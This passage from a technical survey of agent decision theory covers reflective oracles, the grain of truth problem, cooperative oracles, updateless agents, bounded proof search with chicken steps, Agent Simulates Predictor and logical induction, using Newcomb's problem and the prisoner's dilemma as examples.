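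The world may contain other agents of the same kind. Each makes one oracle call and halts, so a program that runs the world does not loop forever with agents simulating each other. An agent needs no more computational power than its opponents, because the agents and the world are all programs with access to the same oracle.

If several such agents play a game, they play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In matching pennies, suppose the players choose heads with probabilities x and y. For the first player, heads wins with probability y and tails with probability 1 − y, so the first player's version of E outputs 1 with probability (y − (1 − y) + 1) / 2 = y. For the second player, the same calculation gives 1 − x. The oracle therefore makes the first player choose heads if y is above ½ and tails if it is below, and makes the second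 player choose heads if x is below ½ and tails if it is above. Only x = y = ½ satisfies both conditions. Neither player's code contains a coin flip, so the randomness comes entirely from the oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues also use Nash equilibria to obtain oracle answers. For a finite set of queries about programs that call the oracle only on each other and make a limited number of calls, they construct a game whose Nash equilibria supply consistent answers.

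### The grain of truth problem

In these games, each player can determine the others' strategies by asking the oracle about their code. Players who do not know each other's code have to learn from experience. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium if each responds optimally to its beliefs and those beliefs give positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

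Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may be outside it. A learner usually has to be more powerful than what it learns about, as Solomonoff induction is.

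Their solution is the class of all strategies that a program with a given reflective oracle can carry out. It contains every computable strategy. It also contains the optimal responses to beliefs about the class, for two reasons:

- A mixture of all the strategies is itself in the class. Some programs in the mixture never halt, but the oracle assigns outputs to them, so the mixture always gives proper probabilities.
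- For any environment in the class, a program with the oracle can estimate the value of each action and find the best one with a query like the one about E. If two actions have exactly the same value, the oracle may choose at random, which does no harm.

An optimal learner may still do badly if it does not know the game. In an example from the same paper, two players repeat matching pennies without knowing the rules or that they have an opponent. The first always repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The second wins only a third of the time and could do much better, but it believes with near certainty that any other action would lead to a reward of 0 forever, so it never tries one and never discovers its mistake.

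Players can avoid this trap with Thompson sampling. From time to time, a player picks a possible environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts optimally for that environment for a while. Leike and colleagues show that if all players do this, then in any computable game the probability that a player's strategy is within any chosen margin of a best response approaches 1.

The 2016 paper also stated that Kalai and Lehrer's result follows for players who know the game, but it did not construct the strategy class the result requires. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs the class and supplies the proof. Each player believes the others follow a mixture of all the strategies in the class and responds optimally. In a computable repeated game, play then comes arbitrarily close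 to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players do not need to know that their opponents are also optimal learners, as the earlier paper had claimed.

A theorem of John Nachbar rules out such classes for many repeated games, but it doesn't apply to the reflective class, which violates one of its assumptions. The assumption is that for every randomized strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy in the class takes only actions to which the randomized one gives a substantial probability. The reflective class contains a randomized strategy that, in round t, asks the oracle about the t-th program in a list of all programs and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears somewhere in the list, and in the corresponding round it takes an action that the randomized strategy never takes.

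### How hard the oracle is to compute

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is *limit-computable*. This means an ordinary program can output guesses that converge to the right value, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

At stage k, the program considers only the first k queries, runs each query's program for at most k steps, and allows only multiples of 2⁻ᵏ as answer probabilities. It looks for answers that satisfy the definition given the results of these short runs, then tries to extend them to stage k + 1. If no extension works, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. Because a reflective oracle exists, at least one sequence of choices can be extended forever. Each stage has finitely many options, so the program changes its choice at each stage only finitely often.

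The learning strategies that use this oracle are also limit-computable. But a reflective oracle is not a halting oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that no method of deciding whether ordinary programs halt works with every reflective oracle. For example, suppose we ask the oracle about a program that runs another program P and then outputs 1. If P runs forever, the combined program has no output, and the oracle is free to answer as if the output were 1, just as it would if P halted.

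Some reflective oracles do contain this information. Wyeth and colleagues show that an oracle can assign outputs to a looping program in any pattern, including one that encodes which ordinary programs halt, so not all reflective oracles are limit-computable. A reader of *A closer look at program based UDT* (agilecaveman, 2015) suggested using a reflective oracle to decide halting even for programs that call the same oracle. The argument about D shows that no such method is always right.

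The grain of truth results also require all players to share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for real-world players, though they speculate that it may suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

### The oracle chooses the equilibrium

A shared oracle matters because many oracles satisfy the definition, and different ones can lead the same players to different outcomes. For example, suppose two programs each cooperate if the oracle answers "yes" when asked whether the other cooperates with probability greater than ½. There is a reflective oracle with which both cooperate, another with which both defect, and a third with which each cooperates with probability ½. FairBots ask instead whether the other's cooperation is provable, and Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate.

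The game in which two players choose between the opera and a football match has three equilibria. Both players can go to the opera, both can go to the match, or each can go to their own favourite with probability ⅔. The third equilibrium gives each player an expected payoff of ⅔, less than the 1 that a player gets when both go to the other's favourite. Unlike the proof-based agents, agents with a reflective oracle do not break down in this game, but their code does not determine which equilibrium they play. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game like this, some reflective oracle leads the players to it.

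Garrabrant (2017) proposed restricting the choice of oracle in *Cooperative Oracles*. Roughly, a *cooperative oracle* is a reflective oracle whose answers lead to a Pareto optimal outcome, meaning no player can do better without another doing worse. Garrabrant counts only the preferences of the programs involved in a computation, so the oracle still chooses mutual cooperation even if an outsider would like the two programs above to defect.

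Garrabrant stopped the series of posts because a coauthor was writing a formal paper, and later had no plans to return to the subject. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure for finding a Pareto optimal equilibrium in games with any number of players and moves. But according to *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles*, the existing results on cooperative oracles were proved in a different setting from the usual one for reflective oracles.

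A cooperative oracle only chooses among outcomes that the programs' code allows, so it cannot make the expected-utility maximizers cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

### Copies as independent players

These agents defect even against exact copies of themselves. Action 1 is defection, and the payoffs are the same as for the proof-based agents, ranging from −1 to 2. W(a) sets one player's action to a, while the other player makes its own oracle call. Defecting therefore gives a player 1 more whatever the other player does. When the payoffs are rescaled to between 0 and 1, the difference is ⅓, so E outputs 1 with probability ⅔. The oracle answers 1 to both players, so both defect and get 0 on the original scale.

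The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. The prediction and the choice are two calls to the same agent, but W(a) changes only the choice. Taking both boxes appears to pay $1,000 more whatever the prediction, so the agent does so and finds the big box empty. The oracle lets the agent predict its copies perfectly, but the agent still evaluates its actions by causal decision theory.

*Reflective oracles and superationality* describes agents that do better in the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent asks the oracle for both players' probabilities of cooperating. If a small change in both strategies would benefit both players, the agent makes its part of the change with a small probability, and otherwise keeps to the reported probabilities. The oracle's report has to be accurate, so it cannot describe a situation that the agents would change, and the result is approximately Pareto optimal.

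The simplest of these agents cooperates with a program that always defects. A second version defects whenever its expected payoff is clearly lower than what it could guarantee by itself. One can also make an agent demand a larger share of the gains, but two agents that demand too much defect against each other.

Small improvements are not always enough. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing, and hunting hare always yields something. If both hunt hare, a slightly higher chance of hunting stag makes them worse off, so they may keep hunting hare.

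### Updateless agents with a reflective oracle

A post on the Alignment Forum takes a more general approach and changes the oracle instead of the agent's action. The agent is again the single call O(E, ½), but E now compares two runs of the whole world. A "masked" oracle answers 1 to every query (E, ½) in one run and 0 in the other, while all its other answers stay the same. Since every copy of the agent makes this query, the mask changes all their actions together.

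In Newcomb's problem, let x be the choice and y the prediction, with 1 meaning two-boxing. The payoff is 1,000x + 1,000,000(1 − y). If both x and y come from the query (E, ½), one masked run gives x = y = 1 and pays $1,000, while the other gives x = y = 0 and pays $1,000,000. The agent one-boxes, and it also cooperates with its copy in the prisoner's dilemma.

The method fails if a predictor computes the same answer in a different way. Suppose the predictor queries the oracle with (A, ½), which checks whether A itself outputs 1 with probability greater than ½. The mask leaves this query unchanged, so the choice varies while the prediction stays fixed, and the agent two-boxes. For the same reason, the agent does not cooperate with a slightly different program that always gives the same output. Nesov's predictor that runs agent2 causes the same failure in agents that replace only the visible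 calls to themselves.

A natural repair is to replace the masked oracle with a different reflective oracle that gives the desired answer to the agent's query, so that the change carries over to every query that depends on it, but such an oracle may not exist. For example, no reflective oracle can answer "no" when asked whether a program that always outputs 1 does so with probability greater than ½. The agent would have to be built so that both answers remain possible, as the chicken step does for proof-based agents. The post leaves open how to do this with probabilities.

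The existence proof provides an oracle that gives a prescribed answer to one query and satisfies the definition for all others. With this oracle, the predictor's answer about A would change along with A's action. But many oracles may fit this description, and the proof does not show how an agent with the original oracle could run the world with one of them.

Another approach treats the agent's own action as evidence. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes an agent that uses a reflective-oracle version of Solomonoff induction to jointly predict its own actions and observations. The agent takes the action with the highest expected reward, conditional on taking that action. The method gives every finite history a nonzero probability, so the agent can condition on an unlikely action without dividing by zero.

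This agent should be able to learn that its copies act as it does, though Wyeth expects this to require a specially chosen cooperative oracle and has not studied that case. The agent may also distrust itself. For example, an agent that wants to swim to another island may never jump in if it is unsure whether it will swim or let itself sink. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but later marked the proof as broken.

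Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a similar theory for agents that predict themselves as part of the world. A world with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so agents that favor simple hypotheses expect similar agents to behave alike. An agent facing its exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma can therefore treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy cooperates. If their beliefs contain a grain of truth, these agents approach an equilibrium in which each responds optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others.

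Neither of these designs is updateless, because the agents revise their beliefs after every observation. They would therefore refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging after seeing the coin land heads.

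## Replacing the oracle with bounded proof search or probabilities

An ordinary program can search for a proof up to some limit. If it finds none, this shows only that there is no proof within that limit, whereas the oracle would determine whether there is any proof at all. For Newcomb's problem, the weaker information is enough if the programmer knows how long the useful proofs are.

### A chicken step with a length limit

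Nesov worked out a version for agents without an oracle in 2012. Suppose that S proves "A() = 1 ⇒ U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 ⇒ U() = 1,000" in at most L symbols each. The agent applies the chicken step to all proofs up to a length B, slightly more than 2L, and then looks for utilities in proofs up to length L:

```
def A():
    for proof in proofs_up_to(B):
        if proof shows "A() != a":
            return a
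    for proof in proofs_up_to(L):
        if proof shows "A() == a ⇒ U() == u":
            utility[a] = u
    return action with the highest utility
```

Nesov calls the first loop the finite diagonal step. It keeps spurious counterfactuals out of the second loop for the following reason:

1. Suppose a proof of at most L symbols shows "A() = 1 ⇒ U() = 0".
2. Together with the genuine proof about one-boxing, it gives a proof of A() ≠ 1. This proof is only a few lines longer than the other two combined, so it fits within B.
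3. The first loop therefore finds a proof that the agent does not take some action, and the agent takes that action.
4. A is now an ordinary program, so S can trace its run and prove which action it returned. S is inconsistent.

If S is consistent, the second loop finds only the genuine utilities and the agent one-boxes. The proof for the oracle agent had to assume more than consistency, because S could not trace that agent's run.

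S still proves A() = 1, and therefore every spurious implication about two-boxing. But a proof that traces A's run has to cover A checking every proof up to length B, so it is much longer than B. The agent acts before its search could reach a proof that long.

A reader objected that B is part of the agent's code, so changing B may also change L. Nesov agreed that this could happen, though it doesn't in Newcomb's problem, where the useful proofs don't use A's code. The agent needs a B that is still slightly more than 2L after B is written into the program. If B affects the useful proofs only as a number that they must include, L grows with the number of digits in B, so any large enough B works. But no B works if the proofs have to trace A's run, for example to show that a predictor with different code gives the same answer, because such proofs are always longer than B.

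The 2023 post *Threatening to do the impossible* independently proposes a similar rule that doesn't require L. For each action, the program searches through proofs in order of length. If it finds a proof that it won't take the action, it immediately takes it. Otherwise, it moves on to the next action at the first length where it finds a proof that the action yields a particular utility. If PA is consistent, it has no proof that the program won't take an action that is as short as the shortest proof giving that action a utility. The program therefore never relies on an implication that PA can prove only by first proving that the program won't take the action.

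This guarantee is weaker than Nesov's. Suppose a spurious proof has length n and the genuine one has a much greater length L. Combining them gives a refutation of the action that is longer than L, but the program stopped searching at n. The post suggests searching 100 symbols further, which may still not be far enough. The gap can be large, as in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, where a long computation lengthens only the genuine proof. To exclude every spurious proof in this way, the programmer again has to know L.

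Nesov replied that the rule was already known as the chicken rule, and the post now credits it. He added that modal UDT doesn't use the rule, and that its results don't need an oracle either, because Löb's theorem has a variant for proofs of bounded length. The ordinary theorem doesn't apply to an agent that reacts only to short proofs. In the bounded variant, p(k) is a statement about a program with search limit k. Suppose PA proves, for every large k, "if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k)". Then PA proves p(k) for every sufficiently large k, with a proof short enough for the program to find.

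Two FairBots with a limited proof search therefore still cooperate if the limit is high enough. By the same theorem, a careless agent that a Löbian proof can lead to take $5 will do so once its limit is high enough for that proof to fit.

### Looking for lower bounds

The algorithm that Karl proposed in *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* uses neither an oracle nor a chicken step. For t steps, it enumerates proofs of statements of the form

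A() = a ⇒ U() ≥ u

where u is a fraction. It then returns the action with the highest u it has found.

In Newcomb's problem, this agent one-boxes if S is sound and t is large enough for the search to find "A() = 1 ⇒ U() ≥ 1,000,000".

*Proof.* Let u be the highest bound found, and a the action it belongs to. Then u ≥ 1,000,000. The agent returns a, so the antecedent of "A() = a ⇒ U() ≥ u" is true. Since S is sound, U() ≥ u ≥ 1,000,000. Two-boxing would pay 1,000, so the agent must have one-boxed.

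The search may also find "A() = 1 ⇒ U() ≥ 0", which is harmless because the agent keeps the highest bound. A spurious statement is dangerous when its bound is too high, as in "A() = 2 ⇒ U() ≥ 2,000,000". If the search found this statement and nothing higher, the agent would two-box and receive 1,000, so S would have proved a falsehood.

The argument relies on the agent comparing only lower bounds. Karl pointed out that an agent that narrows an interval for each action still needs a chicken step. Without one, even a sound S might quickly prove A() ≠ 1 and then prove that one-boxing pays exactly 0. The agent would compare this with 1,000 for two-boxing and take both boxes, which would make A() ≠ 1 true.

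In any universe, if the agent can prove within t steps that some action yields at least u, it receives at least u. The agent doesn't need a utility for every action, so it still works when one action is hard to evaluate. However, the guarantee is only as good as the best lower bound the agent proves within t steps, and the universe program alone doesn't determine how large t has to be.

The limit t also makes the chicken step unnecessary. Once the agent has run for t steps and one-boxed, S can trace the run, prove A() ≠ 2, and derive "A() = 2 ⇒ U() ≥ u" for every u, but these proofs come too late to affect the agent's choice. Without a limit, an ordinary program could never stop searching, because it might always find a higher bound later. With an oracle strong enough to find the highest bound, the agent becomes the one Wei Dai proposed, which always returns an error.

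One of the two people who devised the oracle model encouraged Karl to look for a way to remove t. He wondered whether an agent could compare utilities without naming them, by proving that two-boxing yields less than whatever one-boxing yields. That exact form didn't seem to work, and he thought an impossibility result might explain why.

### When the agent can compute the prediction

A query to an oracle takes a single step, so the oracle model doesn't account for computation time. Without an oracle, an agent may have much more time to compute than the predictor. Gary Drescher turned this difference into a problem known as Agent Simulates Predictor.

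In Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor and a powerful agent, the agent can simulate the predictor and learn its prediction. Whatever the prediction is, two-boxing then provably pays $1,000 more, so the agent two-boxes. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, but it can work out by general reasoning that the agent will two-box, so it leaves the big box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a less powerful agent could have received $1,000,000.

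*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal version in which one side uses PA and can search through all proofs, while the other uses ZFC, which has stronger axioms, but considers only proofs up to length N. The ZFC side can still reach conclusions about very long computations. ZFC proves that PA is sound and that PA can trace any run that ends, so it can prove "A() = 1 exactly when PA proves A() = 1" without tracing the run itself. The proof must include the number of steps in the run, but its length grows only with the number of digits in that number.

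If the agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses PA, the agent can prove that the prediction matches its choice, and it one-boxes. If they swap systems, the agent traces the predictor's search, finds out what is in the box, and two-boxes.

A commenter noted that in the second case the agent's system, PA, cannot prove that the predictor's system is consistent. One could therefore defend the agent for not trusting the prediction. But the commenter still found it worrying that PA proves that one-boxing yields $0 and does not prove that it yields $1,000,000. This failure differs from a spurious counterfactual because PA derives the $0 from the fact that the box is empty, without first proving that the agent two-boxes. A chicken step about the agent's own action therefore does not prevent it.

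Wei Dai had described similar cases in emails from 2010 and 2011, which he later reposted as *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. In one, the predictor simulates the agent for 10^100 steps and fills the big box only if the simulation one-boxes. The agent has 10^200 free steps. If Karl's agent faces this predictor and t is small enough for its whole run to fit into 10^100 steps, it can prove that the prediction will match its choice, and it gets $1,000,000. If t is much larger, the simulation doesn't finish in time, so the big box is empty whatever the agent does, and the agent gets $1,000 by taking the small box as well.

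In another of Dai's cases, thinking longer helps. A predictor spends 10^100 steps, using any shortcuts it can find, predicting which of a million boxes the agent will choose, and puts $1,000,000 in every other box. The agent has 10^50 more steps than the predictor but does not know the predictor's code. It does well if its choice is hard to predict. In both cases the payoff depends on the computation that produces the action as well as on the action.

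### Deciding before the simulation

Nesov's proposed repair extends the diagonal step to the predictor. Suppose the weak predictor tries to prove that the agent one-boxes, and predicts two-boxing if it fails. A prediction of one-boxing is then always correct if the predictor's system is sound. The agent spends its first M steps searching for a proof that the predictor will predict one-boxing, and two-boxes if it finds one. Two-boxing would then falsify a prediction that must be correct, so the agent cannot find such a proof within M steps. The agent may still be able to prove that if it one-boxes, the predictor predicts one-boxing, which is what it needs to prove in order to one-box.

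Dai did not see how this could work, and reported that Slepnev didn't either. If the predictor predicts one-boxing, a step-by-step record of its run proves that it does, and an agent that searches all proofs up to that length must find the record. It seemed to Dai that the diagonal step could keep the agent from finding it only by causing the predictor not to predict one-boxing.

Nesov answered that M is very small compared with what the agent could compute. The agent finds the conditional statement early and acts on it before it has time to simulate the predictor. Because the agent decides so early, without using its extra computing power, a weak predictor may also be able to follow its reasoning.

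This answers Dai's objection if the conditional statement has a short enough proof, but Nesov had no proof that it does. He listed finding a formal proof that both sides one-box as an open problem. Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat as opponents whose decisions it should make unpredictable. Nesov replied that he was not proposing a complete algorithm, and that it might be good to make all sorts of facts unpredictable in this way.

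In UDT2, Dai's own idea, an agent chooses which program to become and when, so the time it spends thinking is part of the choice. He illustrated it with a prisoner's dilemma in which player B has far more time than player A. An ordinary updateless B is likely to simulate A, treat A's move as fixed, and defect. Under UDT2, A can quickly become a program K that simulates both original players and cooperates only if both become K within a time limit. If B then simulates A, it learns that A has become K and will defect unless B becomes K in time, which gives B a reason to cooperate.

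UDT2 depends on an unspecified "math intuition module" that estimates the consequences of turning into each program at each moment. Dai thought UDT2 also solved Agent Simulates Predictor, but when he reposted the emails he wrote that he was not very happy with it.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

An agent that runs out of time before it finds a proof could instead assign probabilities to statements of arithmetic, condition on "A() = a" for each action a, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. This leads to a new form of the old problem, because an agent that knows enough about its own beliefs can work out which action it prefers and so give the others probability 0, which makes conditioning on them undefined.

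A simple construction shows how the chicken step carries over:

1. List all sentences of arithmetic up to some length, and consider every way of labelling them true or false.
2. Discard each labelling that the first T theorems of PA contradict, and give the remaining ones equal probability.
3. If some action has probability 0, take it. Otherwise, condition on each action and take the one with the highest expected utility.

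If PA is sound, the correct labelling always remains, so the action the agent actually takes has a positive probability and the rule about probability 0 never triggers. All the searches are finite, so an ordinary program could in principle carry them out. PA can prove which action the agent takes by tracing its run, but that proof comes long after the first T theorems. The weak point is the use of equal probabilities, which has no justification beyond simplicity. The expected utilities may depend on how the sentences are encoded.

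The rule of taking any action that has probability 0 gives less protection in a framework by Christiano and others, where a probability distribution can also describe its own values. Benson-Tilsen notes that the rule may guarantee an action only an infinitesimal probability there, smaller than every positive fraction. He saw the problem's return in the probabilistic setting as further support for his suspicion that such agents have to limit their self-knowledge.

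Another way to keep probabilities above 0 is to explore by occasionally taking a random action. When a reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested this, Slepnev replied that the copies of the agent would have to use correlated randomness, which is unrealistic in problems like the prisoner's dilemma. The reader then proposed that, instead of acting at random, the agent only assume in its proofs that each copy has a small independent chance of being replaced by a program that does. Slepnev suspected that this would fail in Newcomb's problem. It would work if the copies were always replaced together, but he thought that assumption was too strong.

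In Newcomb's problem, if the agent's random choices are independent of the prediction, randomly one-boxing has no effect on what the predictor expects. If the predictor expects one-boxing with probability q, a random one-boxer receives 1,000,000q on average and a random two-boxer receives 1,000 more. An agent that evaluates its actions by these random cases therefore two-boxes, as causal decision theory recommends. If the prediction and the choice instead depend on the same random event, one-boxing pays 1,000,000 and two-boxing pays 1,000. Exploration thus makes conditional probabilities well defined, but they can be the wrong ones for an agent with copies to base its decisions on.

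### Updateless agents and logical induction

In 2016, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and others introduced logical induction, a more principled way to assign these probabilities. A logical inductor is a program that gives sentences prices between 0 and 1, which serve as probabilities, and revises them as it computes for longer. The prices must not allow any efficient trading strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This requirement is weaker than that of ordinary probability theory, which rules out every sure loss and so assumes that the reasoner already knows all logical consequences.

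Logical induction has not yet produced a satisfactory updateless agent. Demski and colleagues explain that an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The agent needs to use what it has computed since then without becoming an ordinary updating agent.

Their model for the right behaviour is a version of counterfactual mugging with a biased coin. All biases are equally likely at first, and the agent sees some practice tosses. On heads, it loses $10 if it pays. On tails, it can receive $100 from a predictor. If the predictor gives the $100 whenever the agent would have paid on heads after these same practice tosses, paying is worth −10h + 100(1 − h), where h is the probability the agent now gives heads. The agent should therefore pay if h is below 10/11. If the predictor instead gives the $100 with a probability equal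 to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of which tosses it saw. An updateless agent uses the evidence exactly when the predictor does, and Demski and colleagues want agents to treat the results of computation the same way.

A second obstacle is that these results do not come as a list of separate observations. One can treat the agent's entire belief state as its observation, but a sentence stating all of the inductor's current prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat adds rules for these long sentences so that the inductor's belief changes can count as ordinary Bayesian updates. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this, with further conditions, will support an updateless agent with no incentive to modify itself. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto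 produced a version of UDT that the 2025 paper calls "not a very good one".

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, which builds on the 2025 paper, has the agent learn over many rounds instead of assuming that it knows the value of its later choices. The agent's estimated advantage from modifying itself shrinks to 0 on average. One version of the result assumes that the agent's response to one observation doesn't change the probabilities of its responses to another. A second version drops this assumption but requires the agent to explore by trying every combination of two responses infinitely often, though in an ever smaller share of rounds. The agent can explore without making irreversible modifications by trying the behaviour that a modification would produce.

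Exploration again replaces the chicken step by ensuring that every option actually occurs. But it works only for decisions that recur with stable average rewards. An agent that meets a Newcomb predictor only once has no later rounds to learn from.

### Is an uncomputable definition useful?

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff object that a halting oracle is too much for a theory to require. The objection fits a principle in the same paper, which Demski and colleagues also adopt, that an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. Real agents do new thinking when they meet a new situation, so their earlier selves cannot have worked out every response. A model in which one query settles any question of provability omits most of this difficulty. *Threatening to do the impossible*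 makes the simpler complaint that it felt a bit like "cheating" to give programs an oracle that the formal system cannot decide.

Slepnev defended the approach in the 2011 discussion, writing that the research was trying to define mathematically what optimization means, not yet to build a good optimizer. On this view, the oracle model defines what later work should approximate. Nesov's finite diagonal step supports him, because it reuses the oracle agent's proof almost line by line and adds only the lengths of the proofs. Modal UDT, whose behaviour an ordinary computer can work out, also came from the oracle model.

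Agent Simulates Predictor is the best evidence against treating bounded proof search as a good approximation of the oracle model. An agent that is given more computing time, and uses it, can go from receiving $1,000,000 to receiving $1,000 once it has more time than the predictor, whereas a good approximation should improve as it gets closer to the ideal. The oracle model defines the best action given what is provable, but an agent with limited time also has to choose how much to prove before it acts.
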